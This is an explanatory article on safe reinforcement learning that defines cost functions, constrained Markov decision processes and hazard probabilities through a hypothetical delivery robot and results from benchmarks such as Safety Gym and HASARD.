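# Defining Safety Costs and Estimating Hazard Probabilities in Reinforcement Learning

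## Why reinforcement learning needs a separate safety signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its decisions by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what happens, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. The method has produced superhuman players of Go and StarCraft. Ray, Achiam and Amodei noted in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that most of its successes up to then came from simulators, where an agent can try anything without consequence. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where some errors are unacceptable, either in the finished system or while it is learning.

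### The vocabulary, with a delivery robot

A hypothetical robot the size of a shopping trolley carries boxes from a storeroom to a workshop. People walk along the corridor between the two rooms, and the shortest path runs beside an open staircase. The robot's software chooses a speed and direction once a second.

That choice is the action, $a$. The state, $s$, is everything that affects what happens next: the robot's position and speed, the weight of its load, and where the people are and how they are moving. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that assigns to each state either an action or a probability for each available action. After every action the world moves to a new state, which depends partly on chance because a person in the way may or may not step aside. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. One trip from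 storeroom to workshop is an episode, and its sequence of states and actions is a trajectory.

The score is the reward, $r$. Suppose the robot receives 10 points when it delivers a box and nothing otherwise. To make early deliveries worth more than late ones, designers multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps in the future by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delivery after 40 seconds along the staircase is worth about 6.7 points at the start of the trip, while a delivery after 60 seconds by a longer, safer route is worth about 5.5.

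These sums are examples of a value function, the expected total of discounted reward from a given state onwards under a given policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state and $r_t$ is the reward for the action taken $t$ steps later.

The related function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ gives the same expectation for taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards. Value accounts for what is likely to follow as well as the current reward, so a robot rolling fast towards the top step can have a low value before it has lost any reward. Many estimates of danger use the same form as the value function, with harm in place of reward.

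The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. It makes the strong assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

### What goes wrong with a penalty

Deducting points for falling keeps the robot off the stairs only if the penalty is large enough. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) gives the example of a −100 penalty for collisions and warns that an agent may still choose to collide if it expects enough reward elsewhere. If the delivery robot falls once in a thousand trips on the staircase route, a penalty of 100 reduces its reward by an average of 0.1 points per trip, while the shortcut adds 1.2. A robot that maximises reward will therefore take the stairs until the penalty reaches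 roughly 1,200.

A designer who sets the penalty at 1,200 is relying on a fall rate that nobody knows until the robot has driven the route many times. If the true rate is one in ten thousand, the robot keeps to the staircase until the penalty passes 12,000. A very large penalty can also cause problems early in training, when the robot moves more or less at random. It may find that standing still in the storeroom, for a total of zero, scores higher than anything else it has tried. Ray and colleagues write that too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour and too severe a one may keep the agent from learning anything. The underlying problem, they argue, is that a designer cannot tell before running the algorithm which penalty will give the desired level of safety. They add that a fixed penalty does not limit accidents during training, even if it eventually produces a careful robot.

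The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test tasks, illustrates the alternative with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine and finds out the collision rate afterwards. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it. An acceptable rate is easier to choose than a fine, since a building manager can say that one fall in 100,000 trips is tolerable, but hardly anyone could say how many boxes a fall is worth.

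### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual formal statement of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds two things to the ordinary model, a cost function $c$ and a budget $d$, and it changes the problem to

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$$

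In words: among the policies whose expected total cost stays within the budget, find the one with the highest expected total reward.

| Symbol | Name | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | state | its position, speed and load, and the people nearby |
| $a$ | action | speed and direction for the next second |
| $\pi$ | policy | the rule that picks speed and direction from the state |
| $r$ | reward | 10 on delivery, 0 otherwise |
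| $c$ | cost | 1 for each second in contact with a person or with a wheel over the stair edge, 0 otherwise |
| $\gamma$ | discount factor | 0.99, so each second of delay takes 1% off the weight of a reward or cost |
| $d$ | cost budget | the average total cost per trip that the building manager will accept |
| $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ | expectation | the average over many trips under the policy $\pi$ |

The choice of discount affects what $d$ means. Ray and colleagues sum cost over a fixed-length episode without discounting, so their budget is an expected number of unsafe steps. The manager's tolerance would then translate directly into $d = 0.00001$ if $c$ counted only falls and a fall ended the trip. With a discount of 0.99, an unsafe second one minute into the trip counts for only 0.55, so $d$ is no longer an expected number of unsafe steps. Both versions are in use. Recent work keeps the same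 overall form. For instance, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) poses the task as maximising expected reward while keeping expected cost below a threshold $d$.

A limit on average cost does not distinguish frequent minor violations from rare severe ones. A budget of 0.01 unsafe seconds per trip permits one unsafe second in every hundred trips, but also one trip in two thousand on which the robot pins somebody to a wall for twenty seconds. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) calls the expected-cost condition weaker than a rule that must hold at every step, and distinguishes it from a cap on the probability of any violation. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many critical requirements must hold at every step. Their example is a robot holding a glass, which must not let go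 until the glass is over a stable surface. Bista lists seven notions of safety in the literature, and Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), attribute part of the field's confusion to how little researchers have explored the relations between such formulations. All of these conditions still need a signal, separate from the reward, that indicates whether things are going wrong.

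In Safety Gym, doing the task well and avoiding harm conflict sharply. Ray and colleagues trained agents on 18 simulated navigation tasks, with three runs each, and compared every agent with a standard algorithm that received the reward but no information about cost. The same algorithm with a cost budget earned about 24% as much reward, and its excess over the budget was under 3% of the unconstrained agent's. The designers deliberately filled the courses with obstacles, so the size of the loss in reward is a poor guide to less cluttered places such as a corridor. But the results show that an agent can be very good at a task and bad at avoiding harm without anything in its reward indicating the harm.

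Maximising one fixed sum of reward and penalty does not in general give the same solution as maximising reward under a limit on cost. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a mathematical blog post, shows why with a two-state example. This matters because the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed, seems to make a second signal redundant. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. The robot provides a simpler example. Suppose the shortcut brings one extra point of reward and one unit of cost, and the budget is a third of a unit per trip. The best permitted policy takes the shortcut on one trip in three. Now replace the budget with a penalty $\lambda$ per unit of cost, so that the shortcut is worth $1 - \lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the robot takes the shortcut every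 time and incurs three times the permitted cost. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it never takes the shortcut. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, every policy scores the same, including those that break the limit.

This result is neat but has limited practical force, since few people would want a robot that chooses at random at the top of the stairs, and the post concedes that it is hard to get people to accept randomised decisions. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out the conditions on goals under which the hypothesis holds, rather than confirming or rejecting it outright. The argument based on not knowing the fall rate seems stronger. Even a method that enforces the budget by adjusting a penalty has to measure cost separately to determine whether to raise or lower the penalty.

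A more serious objection is that somebody must still write down $c$, so the constrained approach only moves the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that any technique for learning a reward from human data can also learn a cost. They conjecture that a learned cost will carry over between tasks better than a learned reward, because a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. That is plausible, but they offer no experiment for it. The difficulty of specifying a cost also remains. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, start from the premise that real safety requirements are often too complex or too subjective to specify by hand, and they treat both the cost function and the threshold as unknowns to learn from human judgements.

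### Labels and classifiers

Learning a cost from judgements is mostly supervised learning, which, unlike reinforcement learning, trains a program on correct answers. A person collects many inputs and attaches an answer, called a label, to each. If the possible answers are categories, such as "safe" and "unsafe", the task is classification and the trained program is a classifier.

For the robot, an input might be one camera image, labeled 1 if a wheel was over the stair edge at that moment and 0 if not. The classifier maps each image to a number $p$ between 0 and 1, which represents the probability of "unsafe". Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce a loss, commonly $-\ln p$ for an image labeled 1 and $-\ln(1-p)$ for an image labeled 0. For an unsafe image, the loss is about 0.1 if the classifier outputs 0.9 and about 2.3 if it outputs 0.1. After enough examples, the classifier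 should give sensible numbers for new images that resemble the ones it trained on.

An engineer picks a threshold for the classifier's output, above which the robot stops. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives, which are unsafe states that the classifier passes as safe, but it also causes more needless stops. Changing the threshold can't correct bad labels. If the person who labeled the images overlooked every near-miss in poor light, the classifier will learn to overlook them too.

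A hazard label describes the danger of a single state, an action, or a whole trajectory. Li and colleagues have an annotator compare two whole trajectories, say which is preferable, and mark each as safe or unsafe. Such labels take less work than marking every second, but they are less precise. An "unsafe" label on a sixty-second trip doesn't show which second was dangerous, so the learning algorithm has to infer that from comparisons with other trips.

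### Three questions in one signal

Behind a cost or a danger score lie three separate questions.

Someone has to decide which states count as unsafe. They might treat a fall or touching a person as a failure, but perhaps not brushing a wall. The states they classify as failures form the unsafe set. No amount of driving data can settle this choice, because it is a judgement about what matters.

The hazard probability is the probability that a given state will lead to the unsafe set. A robot two metres from the stairs at walking pace is not in the unsafe set, but how likely it is to end up there depends on its brakes, the floor, the load and the policy that will choose its next actions. This probability is a fact about the world, and it can be high in a state where nothing bad has happened.

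Safety labels can come from a bump sensor, an observer with a stop button, or a log of past accidents. Each source misses some events and misreports others.

Each answer can be wrong even when the others are right. A team may leave glass doors out of the unsafe set. It may list every failure correctly but misjudge the stopping distance on a wet floor. Or it may get both right in principle but train on records from a bump sensor that misses light knocks against someone's ankle. More driving data could correct the stopping distance, but it would not add glass doors to the unsafe set.

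Papers often conflate these questions. Ray and colleagues collect several definitions of safety, including one in which people label states "safe" or "unsafe" and an agent is safe if it never enters a state labeled "unsafe". This definition treats people's labels as the meaning of safety rather than as information about it, so a label can never be wrong. The survey by Zhao and colleagues uses the term "safety critic", a learned function that scores a state and an action, in several ways. In one passage, the critic is a soft penalty that people provide or that the agent learns from the environment. In another, it estimates the chance of continuing to satisfy the constraint. In a third, it gives a cautious estimate of "the likelihood to be unsafe", but the passage then explains caution as overestimating future cost. A likelihood and an expected cost are different quantities. If each second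 of contact counts as one unit of cost, they differ by a factor of twenty for a robot that collides with someone once and then leans on them for twenty seconds.

Unsafe events are easy to detect in a simulator. Safety Gym reports a cost at every time step for each kind of hazard, by default 1 if the agent has just done the unsafe thing and 0 if it has not. The program stores the position of every object, so it can tell whether the robot has entered a forbidden circle on the floor by comparing coordinates. The delivery robot has only a camera, a few distance sensors and a count of wheel turns, none of which directly records that it has touched a person or that a wheel has gone over an edge. Someone must infer those facts from the readings or stand in the corridor and watch, and the clearest evidence about the staircase comes from a robot that has already fallen down it.

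## How a cost term for unsafe states is defined

The same danger can be recorded in several ways, even in a simulator that stores every position. Suppose the delivery robot must keep at least half a metre from people. At each step, the software could record a 1 if the robot is too close and a 0 otherwise, a number that grows as the gap shrinks, or the distance to spare. The choice affects how much an agent can learn from a near-miss and which policies pass a safety limit on the total for a trip.

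### Indicators, graded costs and margins

The commonest cost is an indicator:

$$c(s,a,s') = \mathbb{1}[s' \in F]$$

Here $F$ is the unsafe set, $s'$ is the state that follows the action, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The total cost over an episode is then the number of unsafe steps.

In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues give agents five kinds of things to avoid: circular hazard areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and buttons other than the current target. The simulator returns a separate cost for each kind, along with an aggregate cost. In the experiments, the aggregate is 0 or 1, like the separate costs, so an agent that knocks a vase while standing in a hazard area incurs no more aggregate cost than one that only knocks the vase.

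Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, kept most of these elements and added new robots and tasks. In one task a pair of robotic hands throws and catches a ball, and the cost restricts a joint of the forefinger:

$$c_t = \mathbb{1}\left[\theta_t \notin [-10^\circ, 10^\circ]\right]$$

The joint can physically reach 20° in either direction. An angle of 9.9° has zero cost, while 10.1° has the same cost as 20°. A harder version sets limits on three joints but still uses a single indicator, so exceeding all three limits has the same cost as exceeding one.

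Ji and colleagues describe the cost for running robots as the speed itself, $\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2}$, but their results fit better with an indicator cost, which is 1 on each step above a speed limit and 0 otherwise. The highest totals for agents that ignored cost were about 39 times the cost limit of 25, or roughly 980 per episode. An indicator would give that total if episodes last 1,000 steps and the robot exceeds the speed limit on nearly every step.

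Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, write that indicators are popular partly because it is hard to say how risky the states around an unsafe one are. They object that an indicator gives no warning near the boundary, so an agent has to enter many unsafe states before it learns where they are.

Their alternative uses each accident to learn about the states around it. Suppose a robot drives forward in state $s$ and hits a wall. The method samples states from a small region around $s$ and checks whether the policy would drive forward in each one. The penalty is the fraction of samples in which it would. If the policy drives forward in 40 of 100 sampled states, the penalty is 0.4, and calculating it requires no further collisions. In simulated navigation and standard control tasks, agents trained with this penalty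 entered far fewer unsafe states than agents trained on indicator costs, while still earning good rewards. An engineer must know the robot's size and speed well enough to choose the region, and Marchesini and colleagues leave camera images to future work. The penalty for a given state also falls as the policy improves.

A graded cost can instead measure how bad an event was. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, built six tasks on the engine of the video game Doom, in which the agent sees only a first-person view. In Precipice Plunge the agent climbs down a cave, and its cost at each step is the health it loses. A fall through a vertical distance $h$ costs

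$$c = \begin{cases} 0.1\,(h - 96) & \text{if } h > 96 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

in the game's units of length. A drop of 196 units costs 10 and one of 296 costs 20, while short hops are free. In Collateral Damage the cost is the number of bystanders killed in that step. Armament Burden charges for the fraction by which a load exceeds the agent's carrying capacity.

Proximity can also set the size of a cost. The delivery robot's cost might be $\max(0,\, 1 - d/0.5)$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest person in metres. At 40 centimetres the cost is 0.2, and on contact it is 1. Nobody is hurt at 40 centimetres, so the 0.2 stands in for a chance of harm. The designer guessed this value without estimating the probability of a collision.

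A failure margin keeps the distance and leaves the judgement of severity aside:

$$g(s) = d(s) - d_{\min}$$

With a minimum distance $d_{\min}$ of 0.5 metres, a robot 2 metres from the nearest person has a margin $g(s)$ of 1.5 metres, and one 0.3 metres away has a margin of −0.2 metres. The margin is enough to compute either an indicator cost, $\mathbb{1}[g(s) \le 0]$, or a graded cost, $\max(0, -g(s))$. The margin can't be recovered from the indicator, which is 0 whether the robot has one centimetre to spare or ten metres.

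*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) uses both forms. The cost is an indicator that equals 1 when the margin is zero or negative. The size of the margin determines when the software checks the agent's actions. If the margin exceeds the most it could shrink in one step, no action can cause a violation in that step, so the software lets the agent act without further checks.

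Distance alone is still a poor guide for anything that takes time to stop. Zhao, He and Liu (2022), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, start from $\phi_0 = d_{\min} - d$, which has the opposite sign, so positive means unsafe. They then add a term for the rate at which the distance is changing, $\dot{d}$. In its simplest form the result is

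$$\phi = d_{\min} - d - k\,\dot{d}$$

with a tunable constant $k$. Take a robot one metre from a wall, a minimum distance of half a metre, and $k = 1.5$ seconds. If the robot is standing still, $\phi = -0.5$ and all is well. If it is closing at one metre per second, $\dot{d} = -1$ and $\phi = 1.0$, although the robot is in the same place and has broken no rule yet. The extra term is there because some states outside the unsafe set lead into it whatever the robot does next. The user still specifies $\phi_0$ by hand.

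Signed margins are unsuitable for simple addition because ten steps with two metres to spare would contribute +20 and outweigh a collision that contributed −0.5. A designer can instead take the lowest margin in the episode, or set positive values to zero before adding, which turns the margin back into a graded cost.

### What different totals permit

Ray and colleagues ran episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost budget of 25, so an agent could spend an average of 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe. Very different policies can meet this budget. One policy might spend exactly 25 steps in a hazard area in every episode, while another might avoid hazards in 39 episodes out of 40 and spend all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in a hazard area. Both have an expected cost of 25.

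The table compares the two under different conditions, where $C$ is the total cost of one episode. The limits in every row except the first are illustrative.

| Condition | Formula | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| expected total at most 25 | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 25$ | 25, passes | 25, passes |
| any violation in at most 5% of episodes | $P(C \ge 1) \le 0.05$ | 100%, fails | 2.5%, passes |
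| 100 or more unsafe steps in at most 1% of episodes | $P(C \ge 100) \le 0.01$ | 0%, passes | 2.5%, fails |
| average cost of the worst 5% of episodes at most 100 | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{5\%}(C) \le 100$ | 25, passes | 500, fails |
| no unsafe step | $c_t = 0$ for every $t$ | fails | fails |

The fourth condition uses conditional value at risk, the average outcome across a chosen worst fraction of cases. In the erratic policy's worst 5% of episodes, half have a cost of 1,000 and half have a cost of zero, so the average is 500.

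The better policy depends on what the hazard does. If the hazard is a warm floor that slowly heats the motor, the steady policy's 25 steps may be harmless, while the erratic policy's 1,000 may destroy the robot. If it is contact with a person, the steady policy touches somebody on every trip and the erratic one on only one trip in 40, though for far longer. The second and third rows both limit a probability but rank the policies in opposite orders, so the term "chance constraint" is ambiguous unless it specifies which event's probability is limited.

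Ray and colleagues mention limits on probabilities, on the worst tail and on individual states as possible extensions of the constrained Markov decision process, but their benchmark limits only the expected total cost. They also report the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training, but concede that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a stable one. Kwon and colleagues formally limit the long-run average cost per step, which is 2.5% for both of the policies above.

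Zhao and colleagues write the strictest condition as $C_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le w_i$ for every cost function $i$ and every transition the policy can produce. With an indicator cost and $w_i = 0$, the agent may never enter the unsafe set. With a graded cost, $w_i$ limits how severe each event can be but not how many can occur. A cap of 5 in Precipice Plunge would forbid a long fall but allow any number of medium ones. The limit on individual states that Ray and colleagues mention is looser than it sounds, because it averages over the actions the policy might take. A policy that picks an unsafe action 1% of the time in every state would satisfy a limit of 0.01 everywhere and still commit about ten violations in 1,000 steps.

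Agents struggle to learn under strict safety limits. Tomilin and colleagues ran a version of HASARD in which a violation ends the episode or erases most of the agent's progress. A standard constrained method then earned almost no reward in five of the six tasks, apparently because the penalties made exploring too risky. The exception was Precipice Plunge, where the agent learned to reach the bottom of the cave without a damaging fall. It earned 194, against 38 for an agent with no cost signal, whose episodes ended at its first leap. Tomilin and colleagues suggest starting with a generous cost budget and lowering it towards zero, but left that for later work.

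### A constraint or a large penalty

The case for a constraint rests on the difficulty described earlier: nobody can tell before training which penalty will give an acceptable accident rate. Many constrained algorithms nevertheless use a penalty internally. The Lagrangian method, which Ray and colleagues tested in two versions, solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

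where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are expected total reward and cost. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while measured cost is above the budget $d$ and lowers it when cost is below. The practical disagreement is therefore about whether a designer fixes $\lambda$ in advance or the algorithm adjusts it as the measurements come in.

A defender of fixed penalties can reply that the designer does not need to know the accident rate, only to choose a penalty that is large enough. The mathematics supports this up to a point. Let $\pi_0$ be a policy that never incurs cost, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. Since $\pi^*$ scores at least as well as $\pi_0$,

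$$J_r(\pi^*) - \lambda J_c(\pi^*) \ge J_r(\pi_0) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad J_c(\pi^*) \le \frac{J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_0)}{\lambda}$$

The delivery robot gains at most about 1.2 points per trip by taking the stairs. If its longer route carries no risk, a penalty of 120,000 guarantees that the best policy falls no more than once in 100,000 trips, whatever the true fall rate on the stairs. A penalty can therefore limit risk better than the usual argument for constraints acknowledges.

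Such a severe penalty has two weaknesses. The guarantee covers only the best policy, which training may not find under it. The penalty also pushes cost towards zero even where the designer was willing to accept some. If the budget allows 25 unsafe steps and using them would earn substantial reward, the agent will still forgo that reward.

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, try to get round the second weakness by making the penalty depend on the budget. In their basic scheme the agent receives its normal reward as long as the cost so far, plus the cost it expects in future, stays within $d$. Beyond that point the reward becomes $-N$, where $N$ is very large. To make the change gradual enough for training, they multiply the reward by a weight that is close to

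$$1 - b^{\,x-d}$$

where $x$ is the estimated total cost. With $b = 3$ and $d = 25$, the weight is 0.89 at a cost of 23, zero at 25, and −8 at 27. In the authors' experiments the method did better overall than several established ones. But it shows that a penalty can replace the constraint only in the last step of the calculation, since the designer still has to supply a separate cost and a budget, and the agent has to learn a safety critic. The multiplication also assumes that rewards are positive. A reward of −1 with a weight of −8 becomes +8, so the agent would gain from going over budget.

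Marchesini and colleagues defend penalties on practical grounds. Constrained methods usually learn a second value function for cost, which is hard to estimate when unsafe events are rare, and these methods do not fit algorithms that learn only the values of actions. Both points are reasonable, but their further argument, that a penalty may leave the best policy unchanged, is weaker. They concede in a footnote that it fails in navigation, where a safe robot has to go round obstacles. Also, if the best policy is unsafe, a penalty that leaves it unchanged achieves nothing.

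HASARD directly tests how much the size of a penalty matters. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents on reward minus cost, with the cost first multiplied by 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2. The table gives the cost and the reward before subtraction for three of the tasks. In the main experiment, constrained methods mostly held cost at around 5 in these tasks, which indicates a budget of about that size.

| Penalty per unit of cost | Remedy Rush: reward, cost | Collateral Damage: reward, cost | Detonator's Dilemma: reward, cost |
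|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.9, 50.5 | 109.6, 41.3 | 35.3, 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 57.0, 23.1 | 86.7, 33.2 | 27.9, 10.3 |
| 1.0 | 18.3, 6.0 | 64.8, 24.6 | 18.4, 6.4 |
| 2.0 | 0.0, 0.03 | 30.4, 8.6 | 0.6, 0.2 |

In Remedy Rush, where the agent collects medical supplies and must avoid harmful items, a penalty of 1 leaves cost slightly too high and a penalty of 2 stops the agent collecting anything. In Collateral Damage, a penalty of 2 is still too small. In Precipice Plunge, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1 cuts cost from 399 to 2. A designer could search between these values, but would have to repeat the search for every task and every new budget, and each guess would take a full training run.

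These figures are best compared only with one another. In the main experiment, an agent that ignored cost earned 50.8 in Remedy Rush, well below the 94.9 that the lightly penalised agent earned here, so something besides the penalty must differ between the two sets of runs.

In the main experiment, Tomilin and colleagues used a fixed penalty of 1, which they say they chose arbitrarily. In the easiest version of Precipice Plunge, the agent earned a reward of 238 at a cost of 0.7, the highest reward of any method within the budget. In Remedy Rush, the same penalty gave a reward of 28.2 at a cost of 6.8, while a constrained method that adjusts its penalty with a feedback controller earned 38.2 at a cost of 4.9. A fixed penalty can therefore produce an excellent balance between reward and cost, but the designer cannot choose that balance in advance.

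An agent may still exceed its cost limit. Ji and colleagues found that a Lagrangian method exceeded the limit in 6 of 20 navigation tasks, with a cost more than two and a half times the limit in the worst case. On six speed-limited tasks, the same method cut cost by 98% and reward by 45%. Ji and colleagues link the less stable navigation results to the much greater randomness in those tasks.

### Choices behind the formula

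Someone has to list the harms before a cost term can work. Some of the easier Safety Gym tasks contain a vase or a pillar that carries no cost, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge. This is harmless in a benchmark, but an agent in such a task could smash the vase in every episode and still get a perfect safety score. A cost on other hazards might make that more likely if the shortest path around a hazard area runs through the vase. In the workshop corridor, a robot that incurs a cost for coming close to people but none for touching glass doors has a reason to stay close to the doors.

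A benchmark's omissions also influence which problems researchers work on. Ji and colleagues call human-centred constraints paramount where people and AI systems work together, and acknowledge that Safety-Gymnasium does not fully include them. Its costs mostly concern objects, boundaries, speeds and joint angles, which a simulator can check easily.

Once the list has more than one entry, the designer has to decide how the harms compare. The cost in HASARD's Detonator's Dilemma, where the agent blows up barrels near wandering creatures, is

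$$c_t = n_t + 0.04\,(H_{t-1} - H_t)$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of neutral creatures killed at step $t$ and $H_t$ is the agent's health. The factor 0.04 makes killing one creature count the same as losing 25 points of health, so killing four counts the same as losing all 100. This weighting hardly matters in a game, but a real robot would need a similar figure to weigh a person's bruised shin against its own broken motor, and choosing that figure would be a moral judgement.

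A 0/1 aggregate also sets an exchange rate between harms, since it treats every listed harm as equally bad. Separate budgets would avoid this comparison, and a constrained Markov decision process allows one for each cost function. Safety Gym provides the separate signals this requires, but Ray and colleagues combined them into a single constraint for their experiments. With a single budget, an agent may use all of it on whichever harm brings the most reward. For example, according to the description of Detonator's Dilemma, some creatures drop better weapons when they die, so an agent can kill them to destroy more barrels afterwards.

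The budget often has little to do with anyone's tolerance for harm. Ray and colleagues leave the threshold to the system's human designer and treat their own value, 25, as an experimental setting. Ji and colleagues also used 25, as did Zhang and Guo to illustrate their method. Tomilin and colleagues chose their default budgets by experiment, to make the tasks difficult while leaving some room for error. These are sensible choices for testing algorithms, but they don't help the building manager, who has to start from how many injuries are acceptable and for whom. When Tomilin and colleagues tightened the budgets, reward fell, in some tasks disproportionately. A manager who sees this result before setting that limit may be tempted to choose a budget that keeps deliveries fast.

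All this supports the view of Marchesini and colleagues that writing an informative cost function involves the same problems as writing a reward, because risk around unsafe states is hard to quantify. According to Ray and colleagues, researchers who learn objectives from human data have a related worry that handwritten specifications fail because they leave out some unsafe behaviour or accidentally encourage it.

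Ray and colleagues argue that a cost is easier to define than a reward because a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost makes the system no safer in any useful sense. If half a metre is enough space for a pedestrian, the designer need not decide how much better two metres would be. Reward rarely has such a point, since a faster delivery is nearly always better than a slower one. They also conjecture that separating what to do from what not to do narrows the search for good behaviour, so an algorithm should need less data to learn it.

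The saturation argument seems right for a single, well-understood harm with a clear boundary, where an indicator is easy to write because it leaves severity out. Much of the difficulty returns when harms of different severity share a budget, or when the designer wants the cost to warn of danger before the boundary. Separate budgets help with the first problem because the designer decides how much of each harm is tolerable instead of how many bruises equal a broken motor. They don't help with a hazard that nobody listed, because its cost is zero under both an indicator and a graded cost.

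## What the hazard probability of a state means

A cost function records when the robot's wheel goes over the stair edge. To brake in time, the robot needs a number that measures its danger in the seconds before, while it is still upright. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) gave an early definition of such a number in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. One of their examples was a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure passes a threshold. They thought it inappropriate to count an explosion as lost yield when lives are at stake, so they treated risk as a separate quantity with its own limit.

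### The probability of ever failing

In their model the unsafe set $F$ consists of error states, and an episode ends as soon as the agent enters one. An episode can also end harmlessly, for example with a delivery. The risk of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the probability of ending up in an error state:

$$\rho^\pi(s) = P_\pi\left(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right)$$

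Reinforcement learning algorithms estimate expected sums, so Geibel and Wysotzki had to show that this probability is also an expected sum. Their proof adds a dummy state in which every finished episode comes to rest. Moving from an error state into the dummy state costs 1, and every other move costs nothing. The agent can make the costly move only once, so the total cost of an episode, $C$, is 1 if the agent reached an error state and 0 if it did not. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 equals the probability that it is 1:

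$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C \mid s_0 = s] = 1 \cdot P(C=1) + 0 \cdot P(C=0) = \rho^\pi(s)$$

The proof requires that the cost occurs at most once and that the sum is undiscounted. If a robot beside the stairs has a 0.01 chance of falling at each time step, a helper puts it back after every fall, and each fall has a cost of 1, then the expected cost over 100 time steps is 1, but the probability of at least one fall is only 0.63. This probability can never exceed the expected number of falls, so a limit on the expected number still limits the probability.

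Because risk is an expected sum, it obeys the same kind of step-by-step equation as an ordinary value function. In a state where the episode has not ended, the risk of taking action $a$ and then following $\pi$ is

$$Q_F^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\rho^\pi(s')$$

and $\rho^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q_F^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions that the policy might choose. The risk is 1 in an error state and 0 in a harmless final state. If an action leads to a state of risk 0.2 half the time and to one of risk 0.04 otherwise, its own risk is 0.12. A program can therefore learn about a distant fall from single steps, by passing the estimate back from each state to the one before.

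### Policy, horizon and information

A position beside the stairs has no hazard probability of its own. If the robot keeps driving there with a 0.01 chance of falling at each step, its probability of falling within $H$ steps is

$$1 - 0.99^H$$

The hazard probability is 0.10 for 10 steps, 0.63 for 100 and more than 0.9999 for 1,000. If a backup policy stops the robot at once, and a stationary robot cannot slip, the probability is 0 for every horizon. A policy that drives past the stairs in 20 steps and does not return gives 0.18. The robot, the floor and the starting position are the same in all cases.

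Geibel and Wysotzki's grid experiment also shows that a state's hazard probability depends on the policy. Eleven cells along two edges of a six-by-six grid were error states, and each move had a 21% chance of going in a direction the agent had not chosen. The acceptable risk was 0.13. Under the policy that minimised risk, all 25 other cells had a risk below this limit. Under the policy that maximised reward, the risk in two of those cells exceeded it, because the agent headed for a goal close to the error states. The policy changes constantly during training, so hazard estimates keep going out of date.

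The horizon has to enter the calculation as well. Write $\rho_k(s)$ for the probability of failing within $k$ steps. Then $\rho_0(s)$ is 1 in the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere, and for a state outside the unsafe set

$$\rho_{k+1}(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\rho_k(s')\right]$$

For the robot beside the stairs, the hazard probability is 0.01 over one step and $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0199$ over two, because the second step matters only if the robot survived the first. A program that learns this version must take the number of steps left as an input.

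The hazard probability also depends on what the agent knows. Geibel and Wysotzki applied their method to a tank with a random inflow, where failure meant that the water level left a permitted range within 16 time steps. An agent that knows only the time can assign just one failure probability to each step. If it also remembers that it has kept the outlet shut since the start, it can conclude that the tank is more likely to overflow. Both estimates are correct given what each agent knows, even though the water level is the same.

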